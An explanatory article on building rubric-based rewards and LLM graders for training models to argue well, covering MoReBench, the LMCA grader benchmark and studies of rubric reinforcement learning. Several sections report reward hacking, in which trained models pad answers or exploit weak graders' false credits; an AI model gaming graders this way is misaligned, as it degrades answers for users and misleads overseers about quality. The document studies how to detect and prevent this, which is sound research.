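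These requirements rule out "some may argue", and they are easier to apply than a scale from 0 to 1. But none of them tests whether the objection targets a central premise, so a student could earn all 25 points with a tidy objection to one the author could easily drop. They also don't require the objection's own premises to be plausible, though a teacher would presumably notice if they weren't.

*MoReBench* (2025) uses process criteria on a much larger scale. The benchmark has 1,000 moral dilemmas, and 53 people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for them, at least 20 for each dilemma. They assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, reasoning logically (which includes weighing the considerations against each other), reaching a helpful outcome, and avoiding a harmful one. They also weighted each criterion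 from −3, for a fault that ruins the answer, to +3, for something every good answer needs.

The team asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever line of argument they took. A second expert checked each rubric and could remove any criterion that assumed a moral claim many philosophers reject. These steps seem to have kept the rubrics from favoring one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for one option and another group wrote one for the opposite option. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. A process reward that favored one side would teach the model the rubric writer's opinions.

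The rubrics also separated good arguments from bad ones, but that test was easier. The experts wrote their low-quality arguments as an average middle-school pupil would, deciding quickly and overlooking most of the issues. Nobody wrote an answer that mentioned every issue without examining any of them, which is the kind a model in training is likely to discover.

One of the published rubrics suggests that such an answer would do well. In its dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has to decide whether to go on when Alex, the team's most reliable climber, shows signs of altitude sickness. Eighteen of the 20 criteria have positive weights, totaling 45 points. An answer can earn 9 of these points by noting that Alex is the strongest climber, that turning back puts grant funding at risk and could damage reputations, and that a colleague named Maya wants to go on. The dilemma states nearly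 all of this. Explaining how the reasoning justifies the conclusion earns only 3 points.

The wording is part of the problem. Most of the criteria begin with verbs such as "identifies", "considers" or "concedes", and a grader can easily treat these as presence criteria. The team's general definitions are better because they require the model to explain why each consideration matters and to identify "important defeaters, if any". But the instructions also require every criterion to be a clear yes-or-no question about one thing, and "weighs the considerations well" is hard to turn into such a question.

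A result about model size points the same way. *MoReBench* mainly graded the reasoning that models write before they answer. In three of the five model families compared by size, the smallest model scored highest. The team suspects that small models write out more intermediate steps, so the grader can mark more criteria as met. When the team corrected the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. The scores also had almost no correlation with results in mathematics and coding. Skill in those subjects may not carry over to moral reasoning, or a score that depends so much on writing everything down may not track reasoning of any kind.

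### A worked example

The two essays in this example and their scores are invented. Both essays argue that it is wrong to kill animals for food, and the trainer gives four criteria equal weight.

Her first rubric has only presence criteria. The essay must state a thesis, describe an opposing view, distinguish two senses of a key term, and raise an objection and reply to it.

Essay A is formulaic. It states its thesis in the first sentence and says that meat-eaters care only about taste. It explains that "meat" can mean the flesh of mammals or include fish, but never uses the distinction. Then it adds: "Some may argue that animals can be killed painlessly. However, killing is still killing." It meets all four criteria and scores 1.00.

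Essay B describes a meat-eater who condemns factory farms but thinks it isn't wrong to kill an animal quickly after a good life. The essay distinguishes making an animal suffer from killing it, and acknowledges that its premise about suffering condemns only the first. It then argues that killing deprives the animal of a life it would have enjoyed. The grader marks the criterion on distinguishing two senses of a word as missed, because the essay distinguishes two acts instead. Essay B scores 0.75.

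The trainer now replaces the presence criteria with quality criteria. The objection's score is the product of its centrality, its strength as stated in the essay, and the adequacy of the reply.

| Criterion | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear thesis | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Charity | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Distinction | 0 | 0.8 |
| Objection | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.75 |

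Both essays raise the same central objection, so a criterion that only checks whether an essay raises an objection can't tell them apart. Essay A loses its points because it doesn't explain why painlessness matters and its reply assumes what it set out to prove.

The product has a serious flaw, however, because an objection that really defeats the thesis has no adequate reply and so scores badly on the last factor. The objections that score best look powerful but have a complete answer. Cooper and colleagues ran into a related difficulty with a position that compares selecting a deaf embryo to deafening a newborn baby. A critic appeals to person-affecting views, on which, roughly, an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers know good arguments against them, and the raters couldn't always agree whether to score the critique on its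 first impression or in light of those arguments. The trainer's product rewards this gap between first impression and final verdict, so a model could learn to pick objections that impress the grader and that it already knows how to refute.

The product also penalizes writers for being honest about objections they can't answer. Essay C, also invented, has the same first three scores as Essay B. It presents the objection even more forcefully, scoring 0.9 for both centrality and force. Its writer admits that she can't answer the objection and limits her thesis to animals that suffer. If adequacy means refuting the objection, she gets 0 for that criterion and a mean of 0.63, which is lower than Essay B's.

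The trainer can fix this by redefining adequacy as whether the final thesis claims no more than the objection allows. A writer can then earn full credit by refuting the objection, narrowing the thesis or conceding that the objection succeeds. If Essay C scores 0.9 for adequacy, its objection score is 0.73 and its mean is 0.81. The grader must apply the thesis criterion to the essay's final thesis. Otherwise, a model could earn points by retreating to a claim that nobody denies.

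Even the repaired product doesn't show when an essay leaves out a better objection. A grader who judges only the objection in the essay may not think of the one the writer avoided. She could list the most serious objections to the thesis before she reads the essay's own, and mark the essay down for omissions.

### When easy points make up for a missing virtue

When the criteria are averaged, a writer loses little by leaving out a virtue altogether. If Essay B's writer cuts the objection and the reply, her mean falls only from 0.75 to 0.63. On a rubric with twenty equally weighted criteria, the same cut would lower her mean by at most 0.05, and she could recover that by doing a little better on an easy criterion.

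*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* studied what this does to models in training, mainly on medical advice. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, then measured coverage and appropriateness, each on a scale of 100. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on doctor-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether advice to seek emergency care is easy to find. A second language model applied both sets of criteria and agreed with doctors slightly less often than doctors agree with one another.

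Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. According to the team, this happened because a reminder to drink water earns as much as a correct decision about urgency and is far easier to produce.

They found signs of the problem before training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, which was no larger than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Anyone who writes a rubric for arguments could run the same check by inserting a "some may argue" sentence into some essays and deleting the reply to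 the main objection from others. If adding the sentence raises the score more than deleting the reply lowers it, the rubric needs rewriting.

The team's remedy is to group related criteria and count a group only if the answer meets all of them. A group's score is the product of its qᵢ, where qᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. The group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. In the full method, which they call protocol-level rubrics, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes the whole group fail whatever else the answer contains.

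| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without any change to the criteria, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. A trainer whose model pads its essays therefore shouldn't expect a length limit to solve the problem. But every trained model in the table still gave less appropriate advice than the untrained one. The method still adds up the group scores, so an answer can gain by adding material for another group.

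A variant that gave each group partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, at 36.3, and so did a single overall score. All-or-nothing scoring may therefore not be the important part. In all of these methods, no criterion earns points on its own. The product in the worked example is similar, since a reply earns little unless the objection is serious.

Strict grouping can also leave a model with little to learn from. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each one independently. In a plain sum, going from never to always meeting one criterion adds a third of the group's weight to the average score. In a strict group, it adds 0.81 of the weight if the model meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.01 if it meets each of them 10% of the time. A model that is bad at the whole task therefore gets almost no reward for improving one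 part of it. When the team put all the medical criteria into a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets.

It is unclear how far the medical results apply to philosophical essays. In writing tasks, the plain weighted sum did no harm, and appropriateness rose by 16 points. In science, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points, and grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method. The team thinks medicine suffered most because models could earn points there just by naming things, which hardly worked in science or writing. The science criteria required real derivations, but models still gained by adding correct, unrequested material. An argument rubric with criteria such as "mentions an objection" and "defines a term" probably resembles the medical one. Quality criteria would remove the reward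 for naming things, but a model might still pad an essay with sound but irrelevant points.

For essays, the natural group of criteria is an objection and its consequences. The essay raises a serious objection, states it as its supporters would, replies to it, and ends with a thesis that fits the reply. The failure clause could be that the reply assumes the thesis. Charity towards another author discussed elsewhere in the essay doesn't depend on these criteria and can earn its own points.

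*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) addresses another weakness of sums, which is that very different essays can get the same total. On four yes-or-no criteria, an essay with only a clear thesis and a fair account of the opposing view would score 0.5, and so would one with only a serious objection and a useful distinction. The paper uses a method from educational testing that gives each criterion a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A small network estimates both from the criterion's text. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures.

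Models trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria on average than models trained on weighted sums, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the hardest criteria in medicine and science. These gains are modest and come from one training run per condition. The graders also applied the same kind of criteria as in training, so the gains don't show that the answers were better in other ways. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality, which is doubtful for argumentative virtues because a generous reading of an opponent can weaken the thesis.

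### Penalties and criteria that don't always apply

The medical rubrics had no criterion against needless high-risk tests, so the model lost no points for recommending one. A rubric for arguments needs penalties for faults that its positive criteria don't cover, such as attributing to an opponent a claim they never made, or redefining a word to escape an objection. In *MoReBench*, fewer than one in ten criteria are penalties.

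A model can offset a penalty inside a sum with points from elsewhere. The penalty may also have no effect at the bottom of the scale. With the standard formula, an essay that has no merits scores 0 whether or not it misquotes Kant. *MoReBench* gives credit for avoiding a fault just as it does for a merit, so the essay that misquotes Kant scores lower. A failure clause is stricter, because nothing else in the group can restore the lost credit, and it suits faults that make the rest of the work worthless.

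Penalties can also discourage the wrong thing. The expedition rubric takes off three points for claiming that going on, or turning back, is universally correct, perhaps to discourage dogmatism. In a philosophy essay, the same criterion would penalise a bold thesis, and a model would soon learn to write that the answer depends on the circumstances. A better criterion would penalise claims that are stronger than the reasons given for them.

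Some criteria should apply only to arguments that call for them. A criterion that always rewards distinctions will teach a model to invent them when an argument has no ambiguous words. Likewise, an essay that explains a short valid proof gains nothing from a contrived objection. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes related work by Lv and colleagues (2026), who found that scoring each criterion independently can give credit for a later step when an earlier one has failed. They mark which criteria depend on others and which apply only under certain conditions.

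A trainer can leave an inapplicable criterion out of both the sum and W. But if Essay B drops its objection, and the grader decides that no serious objection exists, the mean of the other three scores is 0.83, higher than the 0.75 it earned by addressing the objection. A model would then gain by choosing safe theses, or by writing as though nobody could disagree. The grader should therefore decide whether a criterion applies from the question and the thesis alone, before reading how the essay handles it. On most disputed questions in philosophy she will find a serious objection, and an essay that ignores it should get 0 for that criterion.

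## Choosing a grader that can judge an objection

A carefully worded criterion about the strength of an objection can still produce bad scores if the grader can't tell a strong objection from one that only sounds strong. Cooper and colleagues found a clear case of this when Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, graded the mistaken critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument. Three experts had scored the critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, but Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and wrote that it identified a fundamental flaw "with precision and clarity".

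The argument was meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", and the critique objects that the first premise, that Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Dahlia believes. An atheist can agree that the Pope believes in God, and in the same way someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations can agree that Dahlia believes Bertie has one. The obligation comes in only with the second premise, that everything Dahlia believes is true. The argument does fail to derive an "ought" from an "is", but not for the reason the critique gives.

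Opus 4 nearly caught this. It noted that the first premise describes a belief, but it treated the "ought" in that belief as a hidden moral claim and gave the critique full marks for correctness. The critique's conclusion was right, and arguments of this kind often do hide an "ought" among their premises, which may have made the critique look better than it was. A grader that gives credit for a right conclusion reached for a wrong reason is rewarding the outcome, which the process reward was supposed to avoid.

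Cooper and colleagues count this among Opus 4's largest errors on their dataset, but call it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. If Opus 4 also gave 0.9 to the sound critique, which blames the second premise, a model in training would get the same reward for either critique.

### How the experts rated the critiques

The dataset contains 442 positions and 951 critiques. The team adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and took others from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. For some of these, the team generated a large number, had its best model graders score them, and kept critiques on which the graders disagreed, along with some that scored highly, whether or not they deserved to. It then made the final selection by hand. The resulting dataset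 is harder to grade than a random sample, which suits a test of graders because a model in training will also tend to find critiques that graders get wrong.

Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each as a check on her. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the team's early-release announcement, mentions ratings that took more than half an hour. The raters couldn't see where a critique came from, though they could often tell when a model had written it. When two raters differed widely, they discussed the critique, and either could add a revised score, but the dataset keeps the original. Cooper also revisited the critiques on which she differed most from the best model graders.

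### Measuring a grader's errors

Cooper and colleagues had to decide how to measure the match between a model's scores and an expert's. The obvious measure, the average squared difference, rewards a weak grader for avoiding extreme scores. If experts gave only 0s and 1s, a model that got 80% of them right would do better by answering 0.17 and 0.83 than by answering 0 and 1. By this measure, only a few of the best models beat a grader that gives every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3. Such a grader would be useless for training because it can't rank one critique above another.

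The team therefore used two other measures. The weighted pairwise ranking error asks whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Take two critiques with expert scores r₁ and r₂, where r₁ is higher. The model's error on the pair is

- 0 if it also scores critique 1 higher,
- r₁ − r₂ if it scores critique 2 higher,
- half of r₁ − r₂ if it scores them equally.

The team averages these errors over the pairs for each position, and then over positions. If a grader reverses two critiques that an expert scored 0.45 and 0.43, the error is 0.02, which is sensible because a gap that small may be noise. Cooper gave the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia 0 and 1, so reversing them would be an error of 1. Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9, but this would add no error if it gave the good one 0.95.

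The custom weighted loss does penalise that mistake, because it compares the scores themselves. Writing Δ for the absolute difference between the model's score and the expert's, the loss is

0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss uses only the overall and clarity scores, weighted equally, because an expert who can't understand a critique can't reliably score the rest. On the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and agreed with her on everything else. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, compared with its average of 0.242 over 933 critiques.

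For a trainer, the ranking error matters more, because only the differences between scores count when training compares answers to the same question. Overrating all the answers equally does no harm, but putting them in the wrong order rewards worse answers over better ones.

### Experts and the best model of 2025

GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time of the tests, came first on both measures. Its ranking error was 0.080, compared with 0.099 for Opus 4, 0.146 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 0.173 for random scores. Some small models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than chance, but others, such as a version of Qwen3-4B, did about as well as GPT-4o. A trainer who wants a small model because it is cheaper should therefore test it first, or she may reward essays almost at random.

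The team also measured how far GPT-5 and human experts each were from Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques. The table gives the custom weighted loss, so lower is better.

| Expert | Critiques shared with Cooper | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

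The experts agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, but they still differed from her substantially. Cooper had made mistakes, some of which she later corrected, so even a perfect grader would have had a loss well above zero.

Several people rated and then discussed 52 of the critiques, so the team could compare everyone with the average of the final scores. The raters' average losses ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards, while GPT-5's was 0.169. This comparison favours the humans somewhat, because their own scores went into the average and they had hours to persuade one another. Still, even before the discussion, each rater was closer to the group's final view than GPT-5 was.

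Many of the disagreements settled in discussion were fairly mundane. Raters had often read a critique or a position differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Some large gaps on correctness arose because raters misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims were true, and these were easy to close. Cooper had also re-checked most of her ratings alone before the meetings, which cut her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best models' scores while doing this, but the team's impression was that they helped much less than looking again.

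Discussion couldn't settle a disagreement among raters about intuitions. One position holds that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. A critique of this position compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth. The objection is that calling only the second unfree is odd, since both have always been in the same condition. Raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A rater who doesn't find the distinction odd will think the example fails, and nobody can show her that she is wrong. A model's score on such a critique will reflect one intuition among several, and a trainer who uses it as a reward will teach that intuition along with the skill of arguing.

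### Reasoning at length and judging by style

Extended reasoning made little difference to the ten models Cooper and colleagues tested it on. Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, for example, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. This is some evidence that the models don't fail for lack of thinking, but the prompt already asked every model to think step by step, so the test compared some reasoning with more reasoning.

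A newer test suggests that some reasoning is better than none. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* draws on the same ratings to compare the scores a model gave immediately with those it gave after written reasoning. Opus 4.8, a later Claude model, had a ranking error of 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it. Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, improved only from 0.108 to 0.100. The test was small, and it used a different selection of critiques than the 2025 ranking did, so its figures aren't directly comparable with that ranking's.

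Cooper and colleagues warn that a grader could also score well on the dataset just by recognising who wrote each critique. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the team wrote in its own style are almost always strong. Recognising the writer would be useless in a training run, where one model writes all the essays.

Untrained graders may have the opposite fault. Qwen 3.6-27B gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques that the experts had scored 0.1 or lower, compared with 10% of 42 equally poor critiques by humans. It may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument. Another possible explanation is that the team had chosen some of the model-written critiques because graders overrated them. Either way, the essays that a trainer needs to grade will be fluent and model-written.

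The researchers then trained Qwen on the expert ratings. It answered with a single digit from 0 to 9, and they took the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability it gave each. This produced a stable score from one pass through the model. Across five ways of dividing the data, training closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8. The trained model scored none of the poor critiques in that test at 0.9 or higher. The gains held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised the wording from training. They acknowledge that it could still rely on some other superficial cue that survives rewording.

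### What LMCA adds

Cooper and colleagues' dataset has since grown and is now called LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* takes its prompt and its ranking error from "the LMCA paper", and both are in the 2025 paper. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also cite the 2025 paper as the source of LMCA in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, where they used the dataset to check whether training a model to avoid gambles had changed its reasoning. According to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, the dataset now has 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, up from 442, 951 and 1,458.

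The scoring method has changed too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes LMCA results and defines the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Higher is now better, and the 2025 losses can't be converted to the new score. Because experts disagree with one another, the team estimates that even an ideal grader would score only about 85.

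LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD makes up 20% and tests whether a model's probabilities and preferences are consistent (for example, it shouldn't rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone). The other 20% is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in decision theory. As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 ± 2.1, and the estimated ceiling is about 91. Its LMCA score must be at least 56, because the two smaller tests can contribute at most 40 points to the index. The best LMCA scores are still well below 85, but index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA scores to start nearing their ceiling around August 2027.

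The LMCA score is a better guide to choosing a grader than the index, because the index also measures skill at decision theory puzzles, which doesn't help a model grade an essay on meat. General reputation is also a poor guide. In 2025 a company's newer and larger models were usually its better graders, but Claude Fable 5, which beats Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks, scored below Opus 5 on the index.

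Even a high LMCA score may not show that a grader suits this kind of training. LMCA computes its correlation over all the critiques together, so a model can raise its score by telling an obviously weak critique of one position from a strong critique of another. A trainer needs a grader that can rank several essays by the same model on the same question, and those will be much more alike. LMCA also uses critiques of somebody else's position. It has no essays in which a writer raises and answers an objection to her own thesis, so it doesn't test whether a grader can recognise a good reply.

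### Setting up the grader

Cooper and colleagues used one prompt that asks for all seven scores and another that asks only for the overall score, but they didn't publish a comparison of the two. In their example of Opus 4's grading, a single misreading of the first premise distorted the scores for strength, correctness and overall quality. Asking for each score in a separate call might stop an error from spreading this way, but the same model could easily misread the premise each time, and every extra call adds to the cost.

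The grader should score centrality and strength in the same call, because only their product is reliable. When a critic objects that approval voting lacks some unimportant property, one call might score centrality against the broad claim and give it 1, while another scores strength against the narrow claim and also gives it 1. The product would then be 1, giving a worthless objection full marks. Charity can have its own call because the grader needs different material to score it, the opponent's text.

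Putting rated examples in the prompt seems worth the effort. Cooper and colleagues found that examples led models to reason much more thoroughly and avoid some, but not all, mistakes like Opus 4's. Their 2026 post describes giving a grader the existing critiques of a position, with the experts' ratings, and asking it to score a new critique of the same position. They call the results fairly accurate but give no figures. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia would be good examples because they share an opening sentence and a conclusion, so the grader can see that neither of those earned the score. However, somebody has to rate several objections for each question the trainer wants to use.

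Training the grader on expert ratings takes more work, but not a great deal more. The Qwen experiment used 343 critiques in its main runs, which would take an expert roughly 30 to 85 hours to rate at 5 to 15 minutes each. In a follow-up on one split of the data, longer training on only 262 critiques cut the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053. The researchers warn that a model optimised against such a grader is likely to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

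Whatever the set-up, people have to check some of the scores. They should mostly check the essays the grader scored highest, because training makes those more common, but they also need a random sample to show how often the grader is wrong overall. The checker should score the essays before she sees the grader's marks, then review her own marks later, since a second look improved Cooper's so much. The simplest method is to give her two essays on the same question and ask which handles its main objection better. If she agrees with the grader on 40 pairs out of 50, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 67% and 89%. That is precise enough to reject a bad grader but not to choose between two good ones. Two people should judge a few of the same pairs, because a grader can't be expected to agree with one expert more often than another expert does.

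The checker should also be careful not to fill in reasoning that a model's essay leaves out. Cooper and colleagues noticed that models sometimes make a correct point, apparently by accident, and then show that they haven't understood it.

### Which virtues a model can grade

Judging whether a thesis is clear is the safest task to leave to a model. The grader can quote the thesis and write down its denial, and a person can check both in seconds. Nobody in this research has measured how well models do this. Judging whether the thesis claims more than the reasons support is harder, because the grader has to follow the whole argument.

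A model can probably grade charity if it is given the opponent's own words. The closest evidence is the check by Ryu and colleagues, in which an expert mostly agreed with a model's choices between reconstructions. But whether a paraphrase is faithful can depend on the distinction that Opus 4 missed, between reporting a belief and endorsing it. Philosophers often describe views they reject, and a grader that confuses the two could mistake a fair paraphrase for a straw man, or the reverse.

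Objection anticipation has the most direct evidence, which supports using a strong model with rated examples and regular human checks. In 2025, a model like GPT-5 could already rank critiques much better than chance, and scores have risen since. People need to check the reply to an objection more closely than the objection itself, because LMCA doesn't cover replies.

Precise distinctions are the hardest virtue for a model to grade. The grader has to notice whether an argument depends on two things that the writer has confused, and Opus 4 failed to do this in a three-line argument. The dataset has no separate score for distinctions, so nobody knows how often models fail in this way. Until someone measures it, a trainer should have a person grade the distinctions in a sample of essays, and give the criterion little weight in the reward if the model's grades don't match.

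## Training a model on the criteria

Grading is harder during training, even for a grader that ranks a fixed set of essays well, because the model learns from the scores to write more of whatever the grader overrates.

### The training loop

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. A stronger model first used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Qwen then wrote 16 answers to a question, and GPT-4o-mini scored each one against the rubric. The training program adjusted Qwen to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, then repeated the process with other questions.

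The adjustment depends on how each answer compares with the rest of its group. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, set out the usual formula. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model writes four essays on meat, which score 0.29, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.81. Subtracting the mean, 0.60, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.20, gives advantages of roughly −1.5, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.0. Training makes the wording of the last two essays more likely and that of the first two less likely, with the strongest effect where the advantage is furthest from zero. A cap limits how much one round of training can change the model.

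The division magnifies small differences. If three essays score 0.75 and a fourth scores 0.76 because of a stray "some may argue", the fourth gets an advantage of 1.7, higher than that of the best essay in the previous group. The formula also gives every word in an essay the same credit. As Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPD Before RL*, the grader reads a long answer against a long rubric and returns one number, which doesn't show which decisions earned it. If a good essay opens with a cliché, the cliché becomes more likely too. Over thousands of groups this evens out for a cliché that has no effect on the score, but one that regularly raises the score will become more common.

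A model also can't learn from an objection that it never writes. If all 16 essays on meat ignore painless killing, no essay earns a reward for discussing it. Zhou and colleagues address this by showing the model some of the criteria while it writes. In each group of answers, one is written with the most criteria as guidance, one with none, and the rest with amounts in between. The guidance shrinks as training goes on, until the model writes without it. They tested the method on writing, medicine, science and following instructions, and report that it brought a 30-billion-parameter model level with OpenAI's o3 on a set of medical conversations.

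### What rubric rewards improved

Gunjal and colleagues compared their rubric-trained models with models whose grader had rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric-trained models scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test made of medical conversations and doctors' rubrics, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain is more trustworthy because multiple-choice questions have correct answers. GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and had also supplied the training rewards, so some of the 31% may come from answers that suited that grader.

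A further experiment on HealthBench compared ways of producing the reward.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

In all three rubric conditions, the grader read the rubric and then gave a single score, which worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts. A rubric seems to help mainly by telling the grader what to look for. It improved the judgement of every grader the team tested and helped the small ones most.

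The team also tried using one generic list of criteria for every question, such as whether the answer was concise and correct. It did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what each question required. A single list of argumentative virtues, such as "raises a strong objection" and "represents opponents fairly", may fail in the same way. A rubric for the essay on meat should probably name painless killing as an objection the essay has to address. Someone then has to decide which objections are serious on each question, and their own philosophical opinions can affect the reward.

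### New credits that a stronger panel rejected

In May 2026, another Scale AI team measured how much of the improvement in a rubric score is real. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. They ran the training twice in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a strong one. GPT-4o-mini is common in this kind of work because it is cheap.

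To check these graders, the team used a panel of three more capable models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel was a held-out judge, meaning it checked the trained model but never rewarded it. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave answers credit they hadn't earned.

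Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. They then measured the share of these credits, weighted by each criterion's importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine: share of new credits rejected | Science: share of new credits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
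| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of new credits were for things that no panel member could find in the answer. These figures are probably too low, because a credit counted as valid if even one panel member found support for it. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, behaved the same way. The panel's scores for the weakly graded models rose a little and then levelled off, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing, so a trainer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

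The panel can be wrong too. It agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but its members may share blind spots with the graders they were checking. These would hide false credits, which again makes the measured share too low.

The team also found a warning sign in the model's own probabilities, which a trainer can use to decide when to stop without running other models. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities move closer together, because the model comes to write as though it could see the criteria. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The measure doesn't show whether the criteria were worth meeting,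 since a model that had fully absorbed a rubric of presence criteria would also look like a success.

### The graders' errors, translated to arguments

The team collected 53,447 false credits and had GPT-5.4 describe why each occurred. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the grader credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In the second, it filled in a claim or reason that the answer had left out. In the third, it accepted something related to the requirement instead of the requirement itself.

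The examples in the next table are invented. They are an inference from medicine and science, since the study included no argumentative essays.

| Grader's error | Share of false credits | Objection criterion | Charity criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The essay raises the objection about painless killing and never answers it. The grader credits "raises and answers". | The essay reports Kant's conclusion and omits his reasons. The grader credits "gives his conclusion and his reasons". |
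| Supplies what is missing | 34.6% | The essay says "killing is still killing". The grader thinks of the animal's lost future and credits a reply. | The essay calls Kant's view "demanding but principled". The grader knows the view and credits a description. |
| Accepts something related | 29.4% | The essay answers an objection about farms that treat animals well. The grader counts it as the one about painless killing. | The essay credits Kant with the golden rule. The grader accepts it as his test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. |

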